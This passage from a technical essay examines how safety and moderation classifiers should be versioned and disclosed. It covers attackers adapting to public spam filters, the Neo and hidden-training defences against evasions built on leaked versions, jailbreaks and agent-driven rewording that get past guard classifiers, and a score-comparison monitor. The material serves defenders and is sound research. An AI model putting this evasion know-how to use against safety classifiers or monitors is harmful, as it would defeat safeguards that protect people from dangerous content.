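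Phishers could nearly always avoid this system by hiding the page from automated checks, which they already did to avoid other defences, so they didn't need to study its weights. It's hard to tell whether attackers ever used their white-box access, because most phishing pages would have passed the filter anyway.

The scores might show whether phishers tested their pages on the filter. Attackers who adjust a page until it passes have little reason to go further, so their pages should bunch just below the threshold, while pages made without regard to the filter should not. Chrome's threshold moved from 0.5 to about 0.9, then to 0.2, and later back to 0.5. If phishing scores rose and fell with the threshold, that would be good evidence of such testing. Pourmohamad and colleagues recorded scores under all of these thresholds but did not check for this, and 100 pages per version may be too few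 to detect it.

### Why attackers were slow to adapt

The most directly supported explanation is that many attackers don't tailor their work to any one filter. SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* cites a rule for the phrase "My Wife, Jody", from a chain letter that had circulated since the 1990s. The rule was public for years and kept matching new spam. Most spammers also bought their software. After a new rule appeared, the software's author had to notice it and release a fix, and customers had to upgrade. SpamAssassin's developers estimated that this could take several months. Mason suspected that many spammers used pirated copies and couldn't get updates.

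The same page says that some attackers did adapt to the rules, especially technically skilled ones such as phishing gangs. How much this matters depends on the harm. If 95 of 100 spammers never adapt, a public rule still removes most of the spam, but when people are seeking help with a weapon, the five in 100 who do adapt may be the ones the classifier is there to stop. The spam figures are totals dominated by the heaviest senders, so they are a poor guide to the most determined attackers.

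Slow adaptation may also mean that attackers had bigger problems than the public filter. Mason thought SpamAssassin was a minor target compared with AOL, whose filters protected far more potential victims. Events outside the filters could also change the amount of spam much faster than any rule did. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009) reports that spam fell by two-thirds when internet providers cut off a single hosting company, McColo, in November 2008, but returned to its old level by early February. Then Microsoft's malware removal tool cleaned up the network of infected computers that had been sending about 60% of all spam, and the total fell again. Where defences like these determine whether an attack is worthwhile, attackers have less reason to study a classifier. A chatbot's moderation system may have few such defences apart from suspending accounts.

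AOL's experience also shows that attackers can work out a secret system. Spammers began adding random text to their messages, and SpamAssassin's developers assumed that the target was an open-source system that recognised copies of known spam. They later learned from a spam program's documentation that the text was meant to defeat AOL's secret version of the same idea. The developers think the spammers worked out AOL's system by trial and error, possibly with test accounts.

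These cases don't show that secrecy was useless, because there is no baseline to compare them with. The public rule that Mason studied lasted a year, but it might have lasted three if nobody outside the project had seen it. AOL's secrecy eventually failed, but it may have delayed attackers by months.

A company could measure that baseline with an experiment. Suppose it writes 40 new rules, publishes 20 at random, and keeps the others secret. If the public rules lose 50% of their matches in six months and the secret ones lose 35%, publication accounts for 15 percentage points of the decline, and the other 35 would have happened anyway. The company would have to keep the rules from overlapping, because a spammer who changes a message to avoid a public rule might also escape a secret one.

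### Cheap AI agents

The SpamAssassin studies end in 2010 and the Chrome measurements in 2023. Attackers adapted slowly in that period partly because tailoring attacks took skill and partly because most attackers had to wait for someone else to update their software. An AI agent that can rewrite a message, test it and try again reduces both obstacles.

Franco's 2026 tests of three Anthropic models, described earlier, give an idea of how much tailoring can help an attacker. Fixed disguises almost never worked, but an attack in which a language model revised each request after a refusal sometimes did, with no human rewriting. An agent could do the same work offline against a downloaded filter, without an account that a company could suspend. Cutwail's customers could already check their messages against such a filter in 2010, but they had to make the revisions themselves.

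Agents also speed up the defence. Mason's answer to the worry about public rules was to publish new ones faster, so the filter could keep up when spammers changed. The six SpamAssassin releases that Calais Guerra and colleagues compared were between nine months and almost two and a half years apart. Sangfor's mostly automated system can replace its guardrail within a day of staff confirming a new threat. But an agent that varies its wording between requests may be harder to notice than a spam program that makes the same mistake in a million messages.

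These results come from a laboratory and a defender, so they show that tailoring has become easy, but not that spammers and phishers have taken it up. Old spam kept circulating for years, which is still good evidence about attackers who don't care which filter they face, but is now much weaker support for assuming that attackers who do care will need months to respond. Anyone with a date-stamped archive of spam could check whether attackers now tailor their messages by repeating Mason's analysis on rules published in 2026. If published rules that used to work for a year now lose their effect within days, while comparable secret rules do not, attackers have started to read the published ones.

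## Building a new version that old versions do not give away

A company cannot take back versions of a classifier that it has published or that someone has stolen, but it can choose how the next version differs from them. Researchers in two projects have tried to make that difference large enough for old evasions to fail.

### Same data, same mistakes

The easiest way to get a different classifier is to retrain with new random starting weights or with the examples in a new order. For some classifiers, this changes nothing. A linear support vector machine (SVM), for example, separates two groups of examples with the straight line that leaves the widest gap between them. There is only one such line, so the same data always give the same classifier.

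Neural networks come out differently each time they are trained, but they still share many weaknesses. Retraining Magika with a new seed, for example, gave little protection against an attacker who trained many copies.

Shan and colleagues tested more ambitious methods, which train a group of models so that evasions of one fail on the others. They deployed these models as successive versions. Even when they also varied the architecture and the training algorithm, the owner could recover from fewer than two breaches on average. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, fell from 92% to between 84% and 88%. Ding and colleagues point out another problem with training versions as a group: the company has to decide how many it will need before it deploys any.

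### Neo

Shan and colleagues built a system called Neo, which trains each version on the usual data plus secret extra data unrelated to the task. For an object classifier, the extra data are computer-generated faces. One set of similar faces gets the label "dog", another gets "truck", and so on for every category, with different sets for each version. Learning these labels shifts the decision boundary, mostly where ordinary inputs don't reach. Accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point on all four image tasks.

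With the shift alone, evasions made on leaked versions still worked on the next version 87% of the time on average. Neo therefore adds a filter. An attacker can optimise an evasion only against leaked versions, so it tends to fit them better than it fits the new one, and the filter exploits this difference.

The filter measures fit by the loss $\ell$, which is $-\ln p$ when a model gives a category the probability $p$. If the new version $F_{\text{new}}$ assigns input $x$ to category $y$, the filter computes

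$$\Delta(x) = \max_j \big[\ell(F_{\text{new}}(x), y) - \ell(F_j(x), y)\big]$$

over all the leaked versions $F_j$. Suppose a leaked version is 99.9% sure of the wrong category and the new version only 60% sure. The losses are 0.001 and 0.51, so $\Delta$ is about 0.51. For an ordinary photograph, both versions are usually about equally sure, and $\Delta$ is close to 0. The owner computes $\Delta$ for known harmless inputs and sets the filter's limit so that it rejects a chosen share of them, such as 5%.

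To count how many breaches an owner could recover from, Shan and colleagues trained 100 versions for each task, then randomly picked some as leaked and another as the replacement. They attacked all the leaked versions together and raised the number of leaks until more than 20% of attacks succeeded on the replacement. With a 5% false alarm rate, the owner could recover from between 7.1 and 7.9 breaches against the most effective of the three standard attacks, and between 8.7 and 10.9 against the other two.

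The filter gets weaker with every leak, because an evasion that has to fool many versions fits each one less closely. On CIFAR-10, the average $\Delta$ of evasions fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven, and the share that the filter caught fell from over 99% to 81%.

An attacker who knows about the filter can look for evasions that fit the old versions less well, but these evasions are less likely to work on the new version. In one test, the attacker aimed for a loss difference just small enough to pass the filter. Fewer than 36% of these evasions fooled the new version, and 37% of those passed the filter, so at most about 13% succeeded.

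Neo also has to run every input through all the leaked versions. After seven leaks, this raised the time per image from 5 to 35 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and from 13 to 91 on ImageNet. Because the old versions sit on the same server as the new one, anyone who breaks in later gets them all.

### Hidden training, step by step

Ding and colleagues, three of whom had worked on Neo, tried to make the new version itself harder to attack. Their method, hidden training, tries to stop attackers from getting inputs assigned to a chosen category when they don't belong there. In a moderation classifier, that category would be "allow".

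Ding and colleagues first train an ordinary model on the task. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and images of the same category form a cluster. The researchers take images from the edge of every category's cluster, not only the protected category's, and multiply their features by a number between 1.1 and 1.5. The resulting points lie outside the clusters, and each version gets one of them as its hidden feature point.

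Ding and colleagues then generate 2,000 artificial images and adjust each one's pixels, in up to 100 steps, until the ordinary model gives it nearly the same features as the hidden point. They label these images as the protected category and add enough of them to equal 20% of that category's real training images. Then they train a new model from scratch. They use only one hidden point per version because several might pull the boundary in different directions and partly cancel each other out.

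Repeating this with other points produces a pool of 50 models. When a version leaks, the owner attacks all the leaked versions together, tries the resulting evasions on every model left in the pool, and deploys the model they fool least often. This method is greedy, since it picks the best next version without planning for later ones. Ding and colleagues also tried the shortcut of choosing hidden points that were far apart, but distance didn't predict how well evasions transferred.

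### The proof in two dimensions

Ding and colleagues proved that hidden training can limit transfer for an SVM that classifies points on a plane. Apart from thin strips in the middle, points on the right are harmless and points on the left are forbidden. The training data form two small circles, far apart. The SVM draws its line halfway between them, so a single hidden point in the gap, labelled harmless, is enough to tilt the line.

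A tilted line lets some forbidden points through. Version 1's line leans one way and lets them through only in the lower half of the plane. Version 2 uses the mirror image of version 1's hidden point, so its line leans the other way and lets them through only in the upper half. No evasion of version 1 works on version 2, so the transfer rate is zero. If the owner had picked the two hidden points at random, they would have been on the same side half the time, and many evasions would have transferred.

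Version 3 has to reuse one of the halves. Its line is parallel to version 1's but shifted towards the harmless side, so it fails on a smaller area. Version 4 does the same with version 2's line, and later versions keep alternating. In the worked example, versions 1 and 2 each fail on an area of 61.4, or 122.8 combined. With four versions in total, version 3 fails on an area of 21.5, all of it inside version 1's. Its compound transfer rate is therefore 21.5 divided by 122.8, or 0.17, and no other version has a higher rate.

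The lines can shift only so far before no hidden point can produce them. A longer sequence has to fit more lines into the same space, so version 3 overlaps more with version 1 and the bound rises:

| Versions in the sequence | Bound in the main text | Bound from the worked calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The two columns disagree for six and eight versions. The area formula gives the lower figures, and 0.40 is the value for ten versions, so the main text probably contains a mistake. The construction also spaces the lines according to the total number of versions, although Ding and colleagues say the method doesn't require that number in advance.

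Attacks can succeed often even when the bound is low, because the bound counts all evasions equally and an attacker can choose the best ones. A forbidden point just left of the centre and near the bottom edge gets past every odd-numbered version, and its mirror image near the top gets past every even-numbered one. An attacker who tries both will always succeed, even with a bound of 0.17.

### Results on images

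Ding and colleagues tested hidden training on CIFAR-10, photographs of seven types of skin lesion, and the faces of 1,283 people. The last column shows how often evasions made on one version worked on another, averaged over a sequence of eight versions:

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, hidden training | Mean one-to-one transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 19% |
| Skin lesions | 88.7% | 90.5% | 13% |
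| Faces | 98.9% | 98.6% | 2% |

The method therefore costs little accuracy, and on the skin lesions the extra images even seem to have helped, perhaps because there were few real ones. Attacks that used all the earlier versions together were much more successful. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Version under attack | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden training | 7% | 26% | 35% | 51% | 61% | 71% | 75.2% |
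| Hidden training with Neo's filter | 1% | 7% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 22.5% |

If the owner accepts an attack success rate of up to 20%, as Shan and colleagues did, hidden training alone recovers from one breach and the combination from four. That is fewer than the seven reported for Neo, even though the combination is supposed to be stronger. Ding and colleagues also tested randomly chosen hidden data, as in Neo, and found that attacks on the eighth version succeeded 99.9% of the time without the filter and 56% with it. In Neo's own tests, the rate after seven leaks was about 20%.

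The two setups differ in several ways that might explain this. Ding and colleagues protected one category instead of all ten, trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 100, and don't state the filter's false-alarm rate. Their comparison is good evidence that choosing hidden data carefully works better than choosing at random. But an owner shouldn't count on seven to ten recoveries without repeating the test on their own classifier.

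These figures are also transfer rates, and there is no baseline for an attacker who lacks the old versions. Such an attacker might achieve part of the 75.2% by training good surrogates.

### Why seven old versions help so much more than one

An evasion built against one version mostly exploits that version's peculiarities, which the next version doesn't share. An evasion that has to fool seven versions at once must exploit what they have in common, and the eighth version probably has that too, since it was trained on the same task data.

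A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose each version's gradient consists of a shared part of length 1 and a part of its own of length 2, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. If the attacker moves an input along the average of $n$ old gradients, the angle $\theta$ to the new version's gradient is given by

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{1+4/n}}$$

With one old version, the cosine is 0.20, so a change that lowers that version's score by 3 lowers the new version's score by only 0.6. With seven, the parts unique to each old version largely cancel in the average and the cosine rises to 0.36, so a change of the same size lowers the new score by 1.07. That is enough to evade the new version if the input started 1 unit above the boundary, while the change made on one version is too small.

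A company that tests a new version only against evasions of one old version at a time will therefore greatly underestimate the risk. The calculation also suggests that hidden training has limited benefit, because it changes the part specific to each version but little of the part that versions share.

### How many good replacements, and at what cost

A pool is useful only if many of its models would make good replacements. Ding and colleagues treated one CIFAR-10 model as leaked and attacked the other 49 with evasions made on it. The evasions worked less than 20% of the time on 25 of the models (51%), less than 30% on 45, and less than 40% on all 49. They picked a leaked model whose evasions transferred poorly on average, so other leaks would probably leave fewer good choices. After several leaks, the replacement also has to resist attacks that combine the leaked models.

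Hidden training adds little time to the training of a single CIFAR-10 model, which takes about 12 minutes on one graphics card. Training the pool of 50 models takes much longer, about 10 hours for CIFAR-10 and 46 hours for the skin lesions. Choosing the next version from the finished pool takes less than 15 minutes, so an owner who trains the pool in advance can replace a stolen version almost immediately. Ding and colleagues lacked the resources to test the method on ImageNet.

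### When nobody notices a theft

Both defences start working when the owner learns of a breach. Ding and colleagues consider this realistic, because companies have intrusion detection and can trace harmful results back to a stolen model. But a careful thief might leave no such signs, and would then have white-box access to the version in use. Neo's filter would not help, because it compares inputs only with versions the owner knows have leaked.

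A company that publishes its weights knows exactly which versions attackers can get. Other companies may not, but they could treat every retired version as leaked and add it to the filter. This would slow the filter down and put all the old versions on the server, where a single break-in would expose them.

### Keeping the extra data secret

A stolen version might reveal something about the hidden data it was trained on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed that the subject of a language model's extra training can be easy to identify, though mixing in other data mostly removes the traces. *WARP* (2026) describes a way to estimate what proportion of the fine-tuning data came from each subject area, using the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports identifying the subject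 area correctly 64% of the time from a model's outputs alone.

None of this gives the attacker the next version's hidden data, because no stolen model was trained on it. The greater danger is that the attacker learns the method and uses it. Shan and colleagues tested this by giving their attacker the whole method, including the image generator. The attacker tried to remove the effect of the hidden data from each leaked version, then trained that version on new hidden data. On CIFAR-10, this cut the number of recoveries from 7.1 to 5.4.

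Shan and colleagues estimate that their generator can produce at least $2^{512}$ different sets of hidden data, which is too many to guess. But an attacker doesn't have to guess the right set if all the versions trained this way share some weaknesses. In the Magika study, attackers who trained many models with the defender's method overcame several defences, but not the secret key. Ding and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains their own pool of models, and someone should do so before a company relies on hidden training.

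### From images to text

No published work seems to have tested either defence on a text guardrail, and there are several reasons to doubt that the results would carry over. One is that hidden training adjusts pixels in tiny steps to reach a chosen feature point. Words can't be changed in tiny steps, so a developer would need another way to produce text with the right features.

Neo's filter also has a smaller range of $\Delta$ to work with when there are only two categories. If a classifier blocks at a score of 0.5, it gives the "allow" category a probability of at least 0.5 for anything it allows, so the loss is at most 0.69, and so is $\Delta$. It could not reach 1.62, the average for CIFAR-10 evasions after one leak. Shan and colleagues tested the filter only on tasks with at least seven categories.

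Many text evasions are also not fitted to any particular classifier, so a filter that looks for an unusually close fit to an old version would probably miss them. Ming and colleagues treat jailbreaks, such as putting a request into classical Chinese, as sets of rewriting rules that work on any of ten kinds of harmful request. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), adversarial requests made with one language model got past four guard classifiers about 82% of the time on average.

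*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports the closest test on text. Leong attacked a small text classifier by adding 20 tokens, chosen using the classifier's gradients, to each harmful request. A monitor compared the classifier's score with a second classifier's and raised an alarm if the gap was larger than for 95% of harmless texts. Of 49 texts that the attacked classifier allowed, the monitor caught 37 (75.5%) with Llama Guard 3 as the second classifier and 46 (93.9%) with another small one. When 20 random tokens were added instead, the monitor with Llama Guard 3 raised an alarm on only 6 of 49 texts, so it was mostly reacting to the optimisation.

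This supports the idea behind Neo's filter when an attacker optimises evasions token by token. It leaves open whether the filter would catch rewordings, because rewording got only 1 of 30 requests past the attacked classifier. The monitor also works less well when the attacker knows more. In a separate test with two copies of a classifier saved at different points in training, an attacker with the weights of both got past both on 6 of the 13 requests that the copies had originally blocked.

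Current guardrail practice is nearly the opposite of hidden training. Sangfor keeps the same base model and most of the training data, and it selects new data to correct the previous version's errors. It doesn't try to make the versions fail on different inputs. At Sangfor's six hours per training run, a pool of 50 models would take 300 hours on the same hardware, whereas a normal update takes 16. Training the pool in advance wouldn't help much, because the models would lack data on the threat that triggers the next update.

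### Accepting or rejecting a candidate

A company can test a new version against its old ones no matter how it trained the new one. Suppose v5 is running and the company has several candidates for v6.

1. Write down the attacker's resources and the limits for every measurement before testing. Fix each candidate's threshold and filters, because changing them later changes the results.
2. Measure detection of forbidden requests, including the new threat and all earlier ones, and false alarms on ordinary traffic. Drop any candidate that fails here.
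3. Replay stored evasions of v1 to v5, then make new ones against all five versions together, with an attack that takes the candidate's defences into account. Use the replay to find old weaknesses that have returned, and the combined attack to compare candidates.
4. Choose the best candidate and attack it again with fresh requests. The lowest of many measurements is partly luck. If 50 candidates all had a true rate of 20%, the best would appear to have about 17% in a test with 1,000 evasions and about 11% in a test with 100.
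5. Run the same final test for an attacker who has surrogates but no old versions. The difference is the history advantage.
6. Attack v5 and the candidate directly with the same requests, and count those for which an evasion exists only on the candidate. Angioni and colleagues found such regressions even in updates that made a classifier more robust on average.

The results determine what to do next, as in this invented example:

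| Measurement | Limit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Attack success without old versions | 10% | 8% | 16% | 4% | 7% |
| Attack success with old versions | 10% | 19% | 18% | 6% | 9% |
| Requests newly open to attack | 3% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

All four candidates detect forbidden requests well enough, but the company should accept only D. Candidate A resists attackers who lack the old versions but not those who have them, so the company should try a model that differs more from the old versions (v1 to v5), perhaps with other hidden data. B is weak against both kinds of attacker and needs better training, since making it differ more from the old versions would gain at most 2 points. C blocks too many harmless messages. The company can loosen C's filter, but then has to repeat the tests, because the attack success rates will rise.

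If someone has stolen v5, the company may not be able to wait for a candidate that meets every limit. An attacker with v5's weights might succeed on nearly every request, so even A would be a large improvement. The company could deploy A temporarily and set a date by which a version that passes all the tests must replace it.

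## Deciding what to publish, share or withhold

A company that replaces a classifier can publish the old version's weights, keep it running for existing customers, release its scores on a test set, describe what the update changed, or list the attacks that worked against it. These reveal very different amounts, so it makes more sense to decide on each one separately than to set a general policy of openness or secrecy. Each decision depends on who would use the item and how much it would add to what attackers can already learn from the current version.

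### What each item gives away

Old weights are the most useful item for both researchers and attackers. Researchers can use them to rerun an experiment exactly and to inspect the model's internals to find out why it made a mistake. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites an evaluation in which attacks succeeded 100% of the time with full knowledge of the target, but at most 33% of the time with realistic partial knowledge. Old weights put an attacker somewhere between these two cases, depending on how closely the new version resembles the old one. If the current weights are already public, as they are for many downloadable guardrails, the old ones add almost nothing to an attack on the current version, so withholding them mainly hurts researchers.

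Some companies unintentionally expose their models by selling products that contain them. Cylance sold its antivirus classifier to home users, and outsiders extracted from the product a list that the company used to prevent false alarms. Malware containing text from that list then passed as harmless. Raff and colleagues point out that anyone could have done this, because the product was publicly available.

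Query access to an old snapshot gives developers time to adjust their thresholds before they switch to the new version. It also gives attackers a practice target, but the company can monitor its use. The company can require accounts, limit the number of queries, and look for people who submit hundreds of small variations. It also has to check who else runs the old version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. Claude 3 Haiku is a chatbot, but a classifier sold through several cloud services could also remain available after its developer withdraws it.

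Researchers can use a model's recorded outputs on a test set to check a published result without having the model. An attacker can use the same outputs to train a surrogate, as researchers did with Proofpoint's spam scores. The risk depends mostly on how many outputs there are and how precise they are. Millions of exact scores would give an attacker a good start on training a surrogate, whereas the share of hate speech detected in each language would be nearly useless.

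Customers use release notes to decide what to retest. Attackers can learn the topic of an update from the same notes, but they could also discover it by sending probes on that topic to both versions. Release notes therefore help attackers most when the old version is no longer available for comparison.

A list of known failures is the hardest item to judge, because it helps defenders fix their classifiers and helps attackers choose targets. A description of the kind of attack that worked is enough for another company to check its own classifier. Working examples add little to that check, and attackers can replay them on every service that hasn't updated.

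### The case for withholding, and the replies

An attacker with old weights can practise for months without sending the company any queries, so the company has no chance to notice a pattern or suspend an account. The attacker's first attempt on the current version may then succeed. Supporters of openness respond with Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system's security should depend only on its key. On this view, if publishing v4 endangers v5, the company should fix v5 instead of hiding v4.

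But Kerckhoffs's principle allows the key to stay secret, and a classifier's weights are more like a key than a design. A company can publish its architecture, training method and policy, keep the weights secret, and still follow the principle. An old key is safe to publish only if attackers can learn little from it about the new one. Someone who has changed a password from "Summer2025" to "Summer2026" should keep the old one secret, because it makes the new one easy to guess. Classifier versions retrained on mostly the same data are related in a similar way, unless the company deliberately breaks the connection, as Google did when it gave Gmail's private file-type classifier a secret key.

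Attackers also learn more from several old versions than from one. In the hidden-training experiments, attacks succeeded 7% of the time with one old version and 75% with seven. A company that publishes each version after retiring it might see little harm from the first few releases, and by the time it sees more, those versions will already be public.

The same collection, however, lets outsiders look for regressions, which nobody can find with only one version. Outsiders may think of failures that the company didn't test for. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested how five commercial moderation services handled hate speech against different groups, including implicit hate speech that avoids obvious slurs, without access to weights or training data. With the same level of access, outsiders can find many regressions by running the same test on each version while it is in service and keeping the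 results. But they can't later run a test that nobody thought of while a version was in service, which is a good reason to keep old versions somewhere, though not necessarily in public.

Publication also can't be reversed, whereas a company that withholds v4 this year can still release it next year. When the history advantage is uncertain, this is a reason to wait for a better measurement before publishing.

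Researchers need classifier versions to stay available and unchanged so that they can compare scores from different dates. Google's Jigsaw unit retrained its toxicity classifier, Perspective API, without fixed version numbers, and told users that it could not announce every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored a widely used collection of prompts (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). By the original scores, from 2020 or earlier, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic. In February 2023 only 11,676 did, a fall of 46% (the paper prints 49%). The researchers also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in a public benchmark that was about six months old. The main toxicity result changed for 13 models and the ranking for 24, with one OpenAI model moving from 35th place to 23rd. Anyone who compared a new model's score with an older model's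 published score could have mistaken an update to the classifier for a difference between the models.

Nobody will be able to repeat even that check after 31 December 2026, when Jigsaw will close the service without helping users move to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. They have asked Jigsaw to release the old models and its instructions to the people who labelled the training data.

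The usual objection to a public release, that it gives everyone access when only a few researchers need it to reproduce a result, is weak for Perspective. Withholding old versions is meant to protect the current one, and once the service closes there will be no current version to protect, unless Google uses close relatives of the model elsewhere.

The last argument for withholding is that details of what v5 fixed help attackers target customers who still run v4. But those customers can't judge how urgently they need to update unless someone tells them what was wrong. People whose content suddenly disappears, such as members of a support group who post about recovering from self-harm, also need to know whether the policy, the classifier or their own writing changed.

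Neither group needs working attacks, though. Support group members need the rule, the reason for the decision, and a way to appeal. Customers need to know how serious the problem is and when v4 will stop running, and the company can tell them privately before it tells the public.

### When hiding a rule works

Legal scholars have examined a more general version of this dispute, because banks, insurers and police forces often argue that people would "game" their decision rules if they knew them. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions hold:

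1. The rule relies on something only loosely connected to what the decision maker cares about.
2. People can change that thing.
3. Changing it is worth the cost.
4. The change gets them a better decision without making them deserve it more.

Under the fourth condition, someone who learns how credit scores work and starts paying debts on time is not gaming the system, because they have become a better borrower.

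Cofone and Strandburg conclude that the four conditions rarely all hold, and that fears of gaming are overblown. Their main examples are loans, jobs and parole, where people would have to change their finances or their past. A content classifier is much easier to game, because a message's wording is only loosely connected to the harm it can do. Anyone can change the wording, an AI agent can do it for almost nothing, and a reworded request for help with a weapon is as dangerous as the original. Their conclusion therefore doesn't apply to the weights of a content filter.

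Disclosure comes in degrees. Banks tell people which facts count towards a credit decision without revealing how much each one counts, and a moderation company can likewise publish its policy and the sources of its training data. Decision makers also have their own reasons to exaggerate the threat from disclosure, since secrecy hides bias and careless work. Measuring the history advantage, or how much earlier versions help an attacker, gives a regulator or customer a number to check.

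Cofone and Strandburg also suggest making a rule harder to game instead of hiding it. Anthropic did this with its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for help with weapons that could kill many people. The first version judged requests and answers separately, so an answer in coded language could look harmless. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that reads the answer together with the request. In tests with human attackers, this change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. It also required 50% more computation, until the company added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier.

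Keeping a rule secret can even hurt its owner. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that expects applicants to adjust their figures and sets its limit accordingly. Suppose applicants with at least 50 points are good risks and anyone can add up to 10 points, for example by moving money between accounts. The lender sets the limit at 60. If applicants know the limit, everyone with 50 or more points reaches it and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes.

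If the lender hides the limit and applicants think it is 57, those with between 47 and 57 points raise their score only to 57, and those with between 57 and 60 do nothing. The lender then turns down everyone who started between 50 and 60, all of them good risks, because the applicants' guess was 3 points too low.

Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss the price of opacity:

$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f,\hat f) - \text{err}(f,f)$$

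Here $\text{err}(f,f)$ is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to the real rule $f$, and $\text{err}(f,\hat f)$ is its error rate when they respond to their estimate $\hat f$. In this model, secrecy can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. Some of the new rejections are mistakes and others correct mistakes. Secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the open rule makes, so it is certain to hurt the lender if

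$$P(E) > 2\,\text{err}(f,f)$$

where $E$ is the group of people whose result changes. In the example, the open rule makes no mistakes, so any change is for the worse.

The researchers also ran a simulation with 20,222 real loan requests. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. The applicants' responses were simulated, and the "correct" decision came from the lending platform's own risk grades, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lender would have lost money.

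For a content filter, acceptance means "allow". Secrecy stops some attackers, but it also stops people who are trying to rephrase a harmless message after a false alarm. Suppose an open filter would get 10% of all messages wrong, and secrecy changes the result for 15% of all messages from "allow" to "block". If 9 of those 15 percentage points are attacks that the open filter would have wrongly allowed and the other 6 are harmless messages, the error rate falls to 7%. The condition above is met only if secrecy changes more than 20% of results, so it can't settle whether secrecy helps here. Ghalme and colleagues also found a case in which secrecy helped the owner no matter how many decisions the applicants had seen.

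Much of the loss in the loan example comes from the lender assuming that applicants know the rule when they don't. If the lender can predict how applicants will guess, it can train its classifier to allow for that. A moderation company is in a better position than this lender because it can see in its query logs how people respond to being blocked. The theory also leaves out old versions of the classifier, which would improve the guess $\hat f$ for both attackers and harmless users. We would need a test to find out which effect is larger.

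### What companies say about updates

Abraham and Bucknall examined the public disclosures of nine companies that sell access to AI models. Eight kept a changelog, but only two flagged changes that mattered for safety, and none tied its content policy to a particular model version. One researcher scored the companies, and the other then checked the evidence for the scores. They count an unannounced change to a safety classifier as a silent update even if the language model behind it stays the same, and they propose requiring companies to disclose such changes within a fixed period.

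Lakera's notes show that a company can help customers while disclosing little. One update reduced false alarms about weapons and improved how the filter decodes unusually formatted text, so a customer who reads the note knows to retest both. But the note gives no figures, so the customer can't tell whether false alarms fell by 2% or by half, or whether the filter now misses more real threats. An attacker learns that older versions sometimes misread unusually formatted text, which is mainly useful against anyone still running those versions.

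Anthropic told the public more about its first Constitutional Classifiers, describing two broad kinds of attack that had still worked. One split harmful material into harmless-looking pieces, and the other disguised the answers. Anthropic published this with results for the replacement, which had already handled a month of real traffic. The old classifiers had raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, whereas the new system refused 0.05% of them. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the new system in 198,000 attempts.

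That timing limited the benefit to attackers, since the replacement was built to stop both kinds of attack. Other companies whose classifiers still judged answers in isolation faced more risk, though they also learned what to fix. Outside researchers learned about the weaknesses but can't reproduce the figures without access to the two versions.

A good note could be as brief as Lakera's but include some of Anthropic's numbers. It would give the date and version, the reason for the update, the categories affected, and the change in detection and false alarms on a fixed test. It would also separate changes in policy from changes in accuracy. Otherwise, a company that starts allowing a topic could report the fall in blocked messages as an improvement in its classifier.

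### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and other services that carry or store users' content. Under Article 14, a service must describe its moderation tools in its terms, including any algorithms. Article 15 requires regular reports on automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and error rate, though small companies are generally exempt. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes or restricts someone's content must give reasons and disclose any use of automated tools. None of these articles requires a company to publish weights or old versions, or to list what each update changed.

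The Act makes allowances for security. The duty to give reasons does not cover deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, so companies don't have to explain their filters to spammers. Article 40 requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society, but a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would create significant security weaknesses or expose trade secrets. Article 42 lets these platforms remove sensitive details from their published risk assessments and audits, but regulators still get the full versions.

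The EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, whether or not they host users' posts. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation up to date, show it to regulators on request, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The public has no right to see the technical documentation, and Article 78 requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential.

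These rules don't clearly cover replacing a classifier. Abraham and Bucknall argue that the current duties attach mainly to the model, while companies often change the filters and instructions around it. The rules refer to "substantial" or "material" changes but mostly lack a clear test for them. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to further training of the model. A company that replaces a small moderation classifier can greatly change what a chatbot lets through without a clear duty to announce it. The law therefore leaves most decisions about a version history to the company.

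### Options between public and secret

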